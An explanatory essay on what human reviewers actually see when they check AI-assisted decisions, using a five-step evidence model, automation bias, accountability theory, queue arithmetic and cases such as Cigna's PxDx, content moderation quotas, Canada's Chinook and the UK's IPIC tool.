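# What human reviewers actually see when they check AI-assisted decisions, and why it matters for accountability

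## What stands between a reviewer and the case?

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions about people, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, whether a bank grants a loan, which applicants an employer interviews and which scans need a doctor's attention first. The AI output may be a score, rank, flag, recommendation, summary or draft. In many cases a person, the reviewer, then checks the output or the resulting decision. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the affected person is the person the decision is about. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) count an arrangement as automated decision-making whether the system makes the decision itself or only produces information on which a person bases one.

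A queue, a case packet and a decision interface stand between the reviewer and the primary evidence, such as an interview transcript, a scan or an application form. The queue is the ordered list of cases that the system or the deployer sends. The case packet is the material assembled for one case. The decision interface is the screen where the reviewer sees the packet and acts on it, including its layout, defaults and buttons. A reviewer can catch a mistake in the AI output only if enough of the primary evidence reaches them, or if the mistake is evident from the output alone.

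### Three kinds of review

People use "human review" for three rather different jobs.

One form of review is sign-off, in which the reviewer confirms an AI output before it takes effect. For example, a recommended refusal doesn't affect the claimant until a caseworker opens it and presses "approve". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, treats this mandatory endorsement as a gate, however routine, because the output cannot take effect without it. The test is purely causal, so the approval is still a gate even if the caseworker approves four hundred refusals in an hour without reading any of them.

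In flagged-case review, the system sends a person only some of the cases. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of research on content moderation, describes classifiers that pass a post to a human moderator when it looks harmful or when the classifier has low confidence in its prediction. The moderator has the benefit of starting with a reason for suspicion, but cannot see the posts that the classifier let through. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence, though its experiment concerned the routing of outputs and did not observe any reviewers. Hard cases may not reach a reviewer either. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, warns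 that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody built a mechanism for handing the case over.

Reconsideration begins when a person affected by a decision asks someone to look at it again. This is a common legal safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses 19 policies on decisions made solely by automated means, twelve of which explicitly include a right to human intervention afterwards. Reconsideration has an advantage over sign-off and flagged-case review because the complainant can point to the error and supply new evidence. But it reaches only people who know about the decision, suspect a mistake and have the energy to object. If the reviewer works from the same packet as before, the complaint may be the only new information they have.

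All of this concerns the review of single cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight" more broadly, to include developers who monitor a system's performance over many cases and compliance officers who enforce legal duties. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is reviewing a case, while a developer who notices that the same tool has become less accurate since the spring is doing a different but equally necessary job, and may never look at an individual scan.

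### From evidence to judgement

Whatever the kind of review, a fact has to survive five steps before it can affect the reviewer's judgement. Take an invented case. A woman claims a disability benefit and tells an interviewer over the telephone, "I can walk to the shop, but then I'm in bed for the rest of the day." An AI system summarises the interview and recommends refusal. The second half of her sentence ought to change the decision, and it can go missing at any of these points:

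1. What the deployer holds. The interviewer fills in a form with a yes/no box for "can walk 200 metres", ticks yes, and keeps no recording. The part about bed now exists nowhere in the deployer's files.
2. What enters the case packet. Suppose instead that the deployer has a full transcript, but it stays in an archive. The packet contains only the AI summary, which mentions the shop and not the bed.
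3. What the screen displays. The packet includes the transcript, yet the decision interface cuts long documents off after the first page. Her sentence is on page six.
4. What the reviewer opens and reads. The screen offers a link to the whole transcript. The reviewer has thirty more claims to finish that day and doesn't click on it, or clicks and skims past page six.
5. What the reviewer relies on. The reviewer reads the sentence, supposes that the system must already have taken it into account, and approves the refusal.

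The order of the steps matters because care at a later step usually cannot make up for information lost at an earlier one. Even a careful reviewer will not find a sentence that was left out of the packet. The reviewer may be able to recover it by requesting the archived file or telephoning the claimant, but that takes time, permission and some reason to think that anything is missing.

Small losses also compound, so a process that keeps most of the facts at every step can still leave out much of the case by the end. If each of five steps kept nine relevant facts out of ten, and the losses were independent, about 59 per cent of the facts would reach the judgement. These numbers are made up, and real losses are unlikely to be independent. For example, a summary that omits the bed also removes the reviewer's reason to open the transcript.

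The summary can also introduce errors. It might state that the claimant "walks to the shop without difficulty", which she never said, and the reviewer would receive this as fact. This is arguably worse than an omission, because a reviewer might ask about an empty field but has no reason to question a fluent false sentence.

The boundary between the third and fourth steps is slightly unclear. A link on the screen gives the reviewer access to the transcript, so a reviewer who ignores it loses the sentence at step four. But if the link is in small grey type under a menu that nobody uses, it seems fairer to blame the screen. Any investigation will have to make some judgements like this.

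### Automation bias

Haste explains some of the losses at steps four and five. Another explanation is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied it in the 1990s with simulated flight tasks. Her final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors that it may produce. A commission error is following an automated instruction or warning without verifying it, or despite other indications that it is wrong. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

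In a simulation described in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students used prescribing software that sometimes raised no alert about a medicine that was dangerous for the patient. A student who then prescribed it made an omission error, which means failing to act because no suggestion came. At other times the software raised a false alert about a safe medicine. A student who then withheld the medicine made a commission error, because withholding it meant acting on a wrong suggestion.

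If the caseworker reads about the claimant's day in bed and still approves the refusal out of deference to the recommendation, that is a commission error. In an omission error, a payslip in the packet might contradict the income a claimant declared, but the reviewer never compares the two because the system raised no flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the same kind of error in clinical work, where a psychologist fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

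Controlled experiments have produced both errors, in and outside medicine. Sometimes people follow bad advice because they haven't checked it, which is a failure at step four of the five-step path. But Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors studies in which some people failed at step five, making commission errors even though they had looked at all the information they needed. This effect is known as "looking but not seeing". Proof that a reviewer opened the right document, or even that their eyes went over the right line, therefore does not show what the reviewer relied on.

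Automation bias involves neglecting contrary information that the reviewer had or could have looked up. If the transcript was never in the packet and the reviewer had no way to get it, accepting the summary isn't automation bias. The term also doesn't apply to a case that the system never flagged and no person ever saw. Calling every missed error "automation bias" blames the reviewer's psychology for errors that may come from what the packet left out or which cases were sent for review.

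People also err in the opposite direction, by trusting a system too little. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes both automation bias and aversion, the habit of rejecting a system's suggestions on principle. An averse reviewer will often override the AI, meaning decide against its output, and will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careful.

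### Accountability, and why the step matters

When a refusal turns out to be wrong, somebody should have to answer for it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives the standard account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

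The actor can be an individual or an organisation. The forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional tribunal or simply a superior, so one benefit decision may involve several accountability relationships. For example, the caseworker answers to a manager, and the agency answers to a court. Consequences need not be punishments. Bovens prefers the broader word "consequences" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot formally sanction anyone, may still be very effective in getting a wrong put right. Transparency alone does not meet the definition. An agency that announces on its website that trained staff check every refusal has told the public something, but it is not accountable for any particular refusal until some forum can question it about that refusal.

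If such a forum examined the disability claim, it would find the same refusal, approved by the same caseworker, in all five versions, but the explanation would be different in each. If the interview form had no room for the claimant's answer, the forum should question the people who designed the form. If the summary dropped the sentence and the transcript stayed in the archive, it should question whoever built or bought the summarising tool and decided what the packet should contain. If the document was truncated, it should question the designers of the interface. If a link went unopened, that may be the fault of the caseworker or of the manager who set thirty more claims for the same day. Only at step five is the caseworker's own reasoning clearly in question, and even there training and instructions may have shaped it.

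Bovens calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. He also describes a shortcut, in which a forum holds the organisation to account for the collective result and leaves the individuals out of it. For some purposes, this removes the need to find the lost sentence. A court that wants only to set the refusal aside, or to make the agency pay, may not need to know which page the sentence was on. But the shortcut doesn't help in deciding whether to discipline the caseworker or what the agency should repair. More training for reviewers will achieve nothing if the packet omits the transcript, and even adding it will achieve little if nobody has time to open it.

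According to Cobbe and colleagues, English administrative law is generally concerned more with whether the process behind a decision was right than with whether the decision itself was. Among other things, decision-makers must consider all the relevant information and must not rely on inaccurate information. A judge cannot apply that standard without knowing what information the decision-maker had.

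Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records of a process may mislead people about where a problem lies. A file that contains the AI recommendation, the caseworker's name and the time of approval will always point to the caseworker, because no one else appears in it.

Poland's public employment service shows how far such a file could mislead. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Its advisors had the authority to override the result, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overriding. The system presented its results in a way that made it hard to tell whether a classification suited the job seeker, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. To someone who saw only the approvals, the advisors would appear to agree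 with the algorithm. The five steps don't cover the managers' prohibition, under which an advisor could have had every relevant fact and drawn the right conclusion but still not have been free to act on it.

### "A human reviewed it"

This is why the assurance that "a human reviewed it" means so little by itself. It establishes none of the five steps, only that a person performed some act, possibly a single click, at some point in the process. It is true whether the reviewer read page six and thought hard about it or received a packet without that page. Whether the law accepts such a check as human review is a separate question with its own tests.

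The EDPS says that adding a person to a decision process does not inherently improve the outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Gaube and colleagues write that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. The caseworker with the truncated transcript is in that position and may not know it.

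A more informative claim would include what the review did to the output. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that extracts figures from financial documents, recommends that evaluators distinguish whether the reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output, or passed an unresolved ambiguity to someone else. A human reviewed the output in all four cases, and telling them apart requires going back to the source document. A reviewer who accepted an error may have had that document open or may never have had access to it.

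## Which cases reach a person, and how long does the person have?

The five steps from evidence to judgement apply only when a reviewer opens the case. In flagged-case review, the system decides most cases alone, and the rules for building the queue determine which cases reach a reviewer. Those rules and the number of staff also determine how long the reviewer has for each case.

### How a queue is made

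Many AI systems give each output a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely it is to be right. The deployer picks a threshold, say 0.9, and sends everything below it to a person. If low scores do go with errors, this directs reviewers to the outputs most likely to be wrong. But reviewers don't see the errors that score above the threshold. In the disability claim, a form whose only entry is a tick beside "can walk 200 metres" is complete and unambiguous, so the system will probably give its refusal a high score, and the refusal will go out without review.

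Risk flags send certain kinds of cases to reviewers, whatever the score. A deployer might flag every refusal, or every payment above £10,000. This is sensible where some mistakes do far more damage than others, but flags cover only the dangers someone anticipated. If the deployer flags only refusals, reviewers won't see the case of a claimant who was given an award at half the proper rate.

A random sample is chosen regardless of the score or the kind of case. Reviewing it corrects very few errors, because a one per cent sample leaves 99 per cent of cases unchecked. It is useful because it includes cases the system decided with high confidence, in proportion to their number, so the deployer can estimate how often those decisions are wrong.

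When AI only sets the order of review, every case still reaches a person in principle. A hospital might use AI to sort scans so that a radiologist reads suspected bleeds first. If the system misses a bleed, that scan goes to the back of the queue, and the patient waits longer than if nobody had sorted the scans. If the staff clear the queue every day, the harm is a delay of some hours. If there is a permanent backlog, or if decisions take effect automatically after a deadline, a case near the bottom may effectively get no review.

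When a system batches cases, a reviewer might receive fifty as a list and approve them all with one click. Every case has reached a person, but the reviewer mostly sees the shared features that led the system to group the cases, and little of what might make one of them an exception.

Deployers can combine these rules, and a reviewer who sees only the finished list cannot tell from it what the rules left out.

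### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, a system decides 10,000 cases in a day and gets 500 wrong. The deployer sends reviewers the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 200 of the errors. The threshold separates out errors fairly well, since one in five cases in the queue is wrong, against one in thirty among the rest. The reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors they see.

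| | Cases | Errors | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Settled by the system alone | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 120 | 380 |

So 76 per cent of the errors, 380 in all, go uncorrected, and no reviewer saw 300 of them. Even if reviewers caught every error they saw, 300 people would still get a wrong decision.

The deployer may not know that those 300 exist. Its records show 120 corrections in 10,000 cases, so a manager could easily conclude that the system is wrong 1.2 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 5 per cent.

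Suppose two reviewers have six hours each. Together they have 43,200 seconds, or 43 seconds a case. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, a reviewer could read some 170 words in that time but would have no time left to think about them. In another version of the disability claim, the crucial sentence was on page six of the transcript. At 400 words a page, a reviewer who started at the beginning would need more than eight minutes to reach it.

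A longer queue doesn't necessarily lead to more corrected errors. If the deployer doubles it to 2,000 cases and keeps the same two reviewers, each case gets less than 22 seconds. Suppose the second thousand cases contain another 80 errors. Reviewers who still caught 60 per cent of all errors would now correct 168. But if having less time per case pushed their catch rate below about 43 per cent, they would correct fewer errors than they did with the shorter queue.

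### One threshold, very different queues

The calculation assumes that the threshold delivers the intended number of cases. Louise Yorke of University College London tested how far this holds in *Beyond accuracy*. Yorke had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked the British Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. The study compared eight configurations. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, named the historical period, or told the model to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

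Yorke then applied one review rule to all eight configurations, flagging every answer with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged 36 per cent of the answers under the default configuration and 0.9 per cent, or about 11 questions out of 1,200, under step-by-step reasoning. The highest share for any configuration was 41 per cent.

The queues also differed in how many errors they contained. Under the default configuration, answers that stayed out of the queue were right 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for all answers, so roughly 240 of the 365 wrong answers would have gone to reviewers. With step-by-step reasoning, the two figures were almost the same, at 68.7 and 68.5 per cent, so only about half a dozen of some 378 wrong answers would have reached a person.

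The experiment shows that changing the prompt can nearly empty a review queue while barely changing measured accuracy, so a deployer who monitors only accuracy would have no warning. It does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. The software took the score from one position in the model's output, using the probability of the most likely topic code there. When the model reasons first, that position may come before the final answer, in which case the score doesn't measure confidence in that answer.

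The experiment covers one model and one task. It includes only eight of the original 17 configurations because Yorke lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted. The review was hypothetical, so nobody knows how many of the flagged errors people would have corrected. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. One MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five configurations classified this as law and crime, while the other three chose social welfare.

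Instead of using scores, a deployer could send reviewers the cases on which several configurations disagree. Yorke did not test this as a review rule, but all eight configurations in the data agreed on 908 questions, and their shared label differed from the human one on 191 of those. A rule based on disagreement among the eight would not have sent those 191 cases to a reviewer.

### Cigna's claims queue

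The American health insurer Cigna has used a much simpler rule for more than a decade. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis code on a medical bill is one that the company accepts for that test or treatment. Cigna automatically pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said that the doctors signed off the refusals in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former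 Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

ProPublica explained in a later article that the average came from internal spreadsheets tracking how fast the doctors worked. An average doesn't show how a doctor divided the time within a batch, so a few claims may have been reviewed properly and the rest not at all.

One refused claim was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden's doctor had ordered to check for a vitamin D deficiency. The test found one. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer examined the medical record and decided the test had been necessary. Few patients get that far, and Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

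In its reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and said that it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through the process. The check takes place after treatment, so Cigna says it denies nobody care, and the treating doctor can resubmit the bill with a different code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other. It also said that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

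Cigna is right that matching codes against a list is not machine learning, but this makes little difference to the reviewer. Cigna does not mention the patient's medical file when it describes what its doctors review. Even with ten minutes for each claim, a doctor with only the codes and the policy would struggle to spot a wrongly entered code or a good medical reason that no code covers.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not interpret this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who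 spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. The court had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so it did not find that the doctors actually worked that fast. It also dropped three of the six plaintiffs from the surviving claims, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never processed their bills and they had no evidence to the contrary.

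The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed a fourth plaintiff from the case in August 2026, leaving two. Later that month, the parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification (permission to sue on behalf of everyone in their position) in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The last brief on that question would follow in March 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so a finding on how Cigna's doctors worked is probably at least a year away.

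### Content moderation queues

Social media moderators also work in seconds. Clyde (2021) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that before a moderator sees anything, the system has already flagged suspect posts and removed some of them. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta took down more than 20 million Facebook and Instagram posts under its policy on violent and graphic content. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), it caught 97 per cent of them before they reached users, probably with AI. That percentage doesn't measure how many removals were mistaken. When a post is wrongly removed before anyone else sees it, only the person who posted it is likely to notice.

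Moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is about 19 seconds per item without breaks. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), a TikTok moderator in Colombia described a daily target of 900 videos, with about 15 seconds to view each. Moderators who missed their targets could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary.

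The Indian moderators often respond by taking the quickest items first, which adds their own priority order to the deployer's. A three-minute video takes as long as nine average items, so a moderator with a quota has good reason to leave it for later or judge it from the opening seconds. The University of Queensland reports that this habit can leave harmful material online and lead to the removal of harmless posts.

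Speed also makes it hard to recover missing context. An invented example is the comment "You're dead on Saturday," which could be a threat or a joke between friends whose football teams are about to play each other. The rest of the conversation may show which it is, but a moderator who receives only the comment has to guess or spend the time meant for several items finding out.

This problem may get worse as the AI improves. RMIT notes that AI still makes mistakes, particularly over subtlety and context, while Meta plans to use it for work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. If AI handles the easy items, those left for people will on average take longer. A quota of 1,500 items that reviewers could barely meet with a mixed queue could become impossible with a queue of hard cases.

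### When errors are rare

More time would not solve every problem, because people who check a long run of correct items become more likely to miss the occasional wrong one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. This seems to be partly because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

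Spotting a tool in a picture differs from noticing that a summary contradicts a transcript, so these percentages don't carry over to benefit claims. If the effect does, it favours a queue in which errors are common. In the illustrative calculation, one in five cases in the queue was wrong. If the reviewers had checked all 10,000 cases, one in twenty would have been wrong, and they would have had about four seconds for each.

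The prevalence effect also makes random samples less reliable as a check on the cases that the system decided alone. Suppose the deployer in the calculation has a reviewer check 200 of those 9,000 cases. On average the sample will contain six or seven errors, and a reviewer who catches 60 per cent will report four. The deployer would then estimate 180 errors among the 9,000 cases, when there are 300. If the rarity of errors makes the reviewer less watchful, the estimate will be lower still.

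## What do the screen and the case packet show, and what do they leave out?

Few organisations publish their internal screens, so outsiders rarely see what a reviewer sees after opening a case. Immigration is a partial exception, because litigation in Canada and freedom of information requests in Britain have revealed a fair amount about three tools: a spreadsheet for visa applications, a system that recommends enforcement action, and an AI that summarises asylum interviews.

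### Canada's visa spreadsheet

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps its files in a database called the Global Case Management System. Officers who work directly in the database have to move between several screens for each application, and the screens load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. In 2018 IRCC began using Chinook, a tool its staff built in Microsoft Excel, which puts the main information on one screen.

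Officers first see a spreadsheet. *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), a Federal Court judgment on a refused study permit, describes one module with columns for details such as age and marital status, and another in which the officer makes the decision. An IRCC affidavit, which the immigration lawyer Steven Meurrens quotes in *Chinook*, adds that several applications share a sheet and that officers can complete administrative steps for them in batches.

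Officers can open the applicant's own documents while using Chinook, but this takes an extra step. When they start the tool, they see a pop-up warning that it "does not replace reviewing documents". This is only a reminder, so officers still need the time and inclination to act on it.

A study plan loses detail when it is shortened to fit into a cell, unlike an age or a marital status. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She applied to study for a master's degree in management in Canada, and her plan explained that she needed the skills to set up and run a workshop. The officer noted that she was 38 and self-employed, and that her child would travel with her but her husband would not. The officer found it "unclear" why someone with a business to maintain would choose to study, although her plan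 had answered that question.

The officer's notes mostly contain facts that would fit in spreadsheet cells. We would expect such notes from someone who read the row and skipped the plan, but someone who read the whole file in a hurry might have written the same ones. The court did not find that Chinook had caused the mistake.

The spreadsheet can also carry warnings. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a briefing for the parliamentary committee on immigration, explains that "indicators" alert officers to a trend or a particular factor of concern, while keywords can mark applications that may need fast handling, such as those for a wedding or a conference. Officers propose them, and IRCC says it does not use them to sort applications. It keeps investigation-related keywords secret because publishing them could help people commit fraud. It also doesn't track the use of indicators across its offices, which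 must make it hard to tell whether officers refuse flagged applicants more often than similar unflagged applicants.

An officer using Chinook may see the results of automated analysis done elsewhere. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. But IRCC's *Processing aids*, a public description of the tool, states that Chinook displays notes from advanced analytics and other automated systems, for example that an applicant is a minor or has another application open.

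An officer must give reasons for refusing an application, and Chinook offers ready-made ones that the officer can adapt. The start-up message includes an instruction to write an individual note if the generated text doesn't reflect the officer's reasons, but using the generated text is quicker. Stock phrases are easy to find in the notes that reach the courts. The notes on Mehrara's refusal share two sentences word for word with those on an earlier refusal of a work permit to a man who wanted to install lifts, including a full stop where a comma belongs after "Weighing the factors in this application". A person reading such notes afterwards cannot tell whether the officer considered the case for half an hour and chose the standard text because it fit, or spent only a minute on the case.

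IRCC measured an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 per cent in a sample of overseas offices in December 2020. Elsewhere it reports that Chinook has raised the number of applications processed by up to 35 per cent, depending on the office. If staff hours stayed the same, a 35 per cent rise means about a quarter less time per application. IRCC attributes the gain to less waiting for screens to load and says the review is no less thorough. The percentages do not separate waiting time from reading time, but IRCC may well be right, especially about offices with slow connections.

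### The missing working notes

Chinook stores no client data. IRCC says this protects privacy by avoiding a second database of personal information. The officer's decision and any reasons for refusal go into the main database, and IRCC says any indicators or keywords do too. The spreadsheet and the officer's working notes are not kept in the same way. The Logic's *NDP calls for independent ombudsperson at IRCC*, a Canadian news report, mentions lawyers' complaints that officers deleted their working notes or produced refusal letters that didn't match the case.

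Mehrara's lawyers therefore had the application, the officer's reasons and a line saying that the officer had processed the file "with the assistance of Chinook 3+". They thought IRCC had produced everything, so they did not ask the court to order it to produce the rest.

This matters because the original documents alone cannot show what an officer saw. The database can hold a complete application whether the officer read all of it or only a single row. The working notes might have helped show how much the officer read, though officers can leave out things that affected their decision.

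### How the Federal Court has treated Chinook

The first test came in *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), after an officer refused Abigail Ocran's application to come from Ghana to study business administration in Calgary. According to IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), the case was meant to settle whether the records the department gives the court in Chinook cases are complete. The Federal Court upheld the refusal without ruling on that point, because the two sides did not directly dispute it. The judge agreed with Ocran that the officer had not really explained why her study plan was unreasonable, but held that this wasn't serious enough to overturn the decision.

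The two sides read this result differently. Gideon Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, wrote that IRCC had wanted judicial approval for Chinook and that the approval "never came". IRCC's later briefing, *CIMM* (2022), pointed out that *Ocran* was the first judgment to mention Chinook by name and that the court had found the officer's reasons reasonable. IRCC took this as support for the view that decisions made with Chinook are as defensible as any others. Both descriptions are accurate, but a court can uphold a refusal without examining the tool the officer used.

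In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the applicant who hoped to install lifts argued that AI had helped to decide his case. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input (IRCC says that Chinook uses no AI), but held that this made no difference because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to judge whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable. The judge wrote that doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

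*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces the later rulings. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to omit a key consideration. In *Safarian* (2023), the judge said that boilerplate isn't automatically improper, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), an officer had failed to respond properly to a detailed study plan. The same judge warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but he did not find that Chinook had necessarily caused the failure.

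*Mehrara* dealt with the missing material most directly. Canadian courts presume that an official has considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. Mehrara's lawyers asked the court to drop this presumption whenever an officer has used Chinook. They also argued that the working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet belonged in the court's record. The Federal Court rejected both arguments. It said the lawyers were speculating that Chinook had constrained the officer's judgement. It also gave no weight to their estimate of how long the officer had spent on the file, which rested on untested assumptions that IRCC disputed.

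Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the judge saw the notes as evidence of what an officer thought, while the court assesses the reasons the officer gave. The spreadsheet only collected information from other sources. Mehrara still won because the reasons did not fit her evidence, and the judge considered it enough to compare the two. According to Karas and Asadi, he also cautioned that systematically deleting what such tools generate may not be best practice, particularly when there are risk indicators.

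Comparing the evidence with the reasons works well when they clash, as they did for Mehrara, but less well when an officer skips the study plan and picks a standard reason that happens to be plausible. *Raja* requires an applicant in that position to connect the tool to a specific error. A record of what the officer had on screen might make that connection, but it no longer exists. The comparison also does little to help IRCC prevent the next mistake, because it doesn't show whether the officer overlooked the plan, couldn't find it, or read it and forgot to mention it.

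### Recommendations for immigration enforcement

Officers using Chinook start from facts about an applicant, while caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, start from a proposed action when they use IPIC ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases"). Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes IPIC as an algorithm that identifies migrants and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group spent a year making freedom of information requests before it received any details. The documents it has since published with its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) include separate manuals for caseworkers and managers, a training guide and an assessment of the risks to personal data.

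The *Guardian* reported in November 2024 that, according to the disclosed manuals, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons. A caseworker who accepts one doesn't have to explain why, and only clicks a button and confirms that other Home Office systems have been updated. The Home Office told the newspaper that IPIC is a rules-based tool for managing work, and that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits. It declined to comment on whether the difference in effort encourages caseworkers to accept recommendations.

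The extra time it takes to reject a recommendation can add up over a day. Suppose, for illustration, that once a caseworker has read the file, accepting takes ten seconds and rejecting takes three minutes. A caseworker who gets 100 recommendations and disagrees with 20 of them will need an hour to reject those 20, but could accept them in just over three minutes. A conscientious caseworker would presumably spend the hour, at least at first. But if a manager counts cases closed but not errors caught, each rejection will lower the caseworker's score.

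It is reasonable to ask caseworkers why they override a tool, because their explanations can reveal where its rules are wrong, and having to explain makes it harder to depart from the rules out of favouritism or prejudice. The same argument applies when they accept its recommendation, which can also have serious consequences for a migrant. The Home Office could ask for one sentence in either case, naming the fact that mattered most. One risk, as Chinook suggests, is that caseworkers who have to justify every acceptance will soon want ready-made sentences to choose from.

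It is harder to establish what else appears on the IPIC screen. In a dispute over documents about the tool, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, decided that the Home Office could keep the remaining passages blacked out to protect immigration controls. This is partly reasonable, because people might evade enforcement if they knew the rules. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether caseworkers see the facts behind a recommendation or only the recommendation.

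In August 2025 Privacy International sent the ICO a complaint, 94 pages long according to Computer Weekly, about IPIC and a second tool, used in reviewing electronic monitoring. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) alleges that migrants "appear" to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. The word "appear" is justified because the manuals show how the buttons work but not how many decisions the buttons change. Measuring that would take data on how often caseworkers accept recommendations and how often they should have rejected them.

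### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has also piloted an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts. A claim can depend on small details in an interview, such as the order of two events or why someone didn't go to the police. The decision-maker gets a short summary, and the transcript is still available.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers this tool and a second one, which finds and summarises policy information about the countries people have fled. In a written answer to parliament in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026), the minister Alex Norris said that decision-makers with the interview summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. These figures imply that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and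 49 with one. The policy search tool saved a further 37 minutes per case.

The interview figures come from 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. Participants logged the information themselves. Such logs are a reasonable but rough way to measure time, and they can't be used to judge whether the faster decisions were as good.

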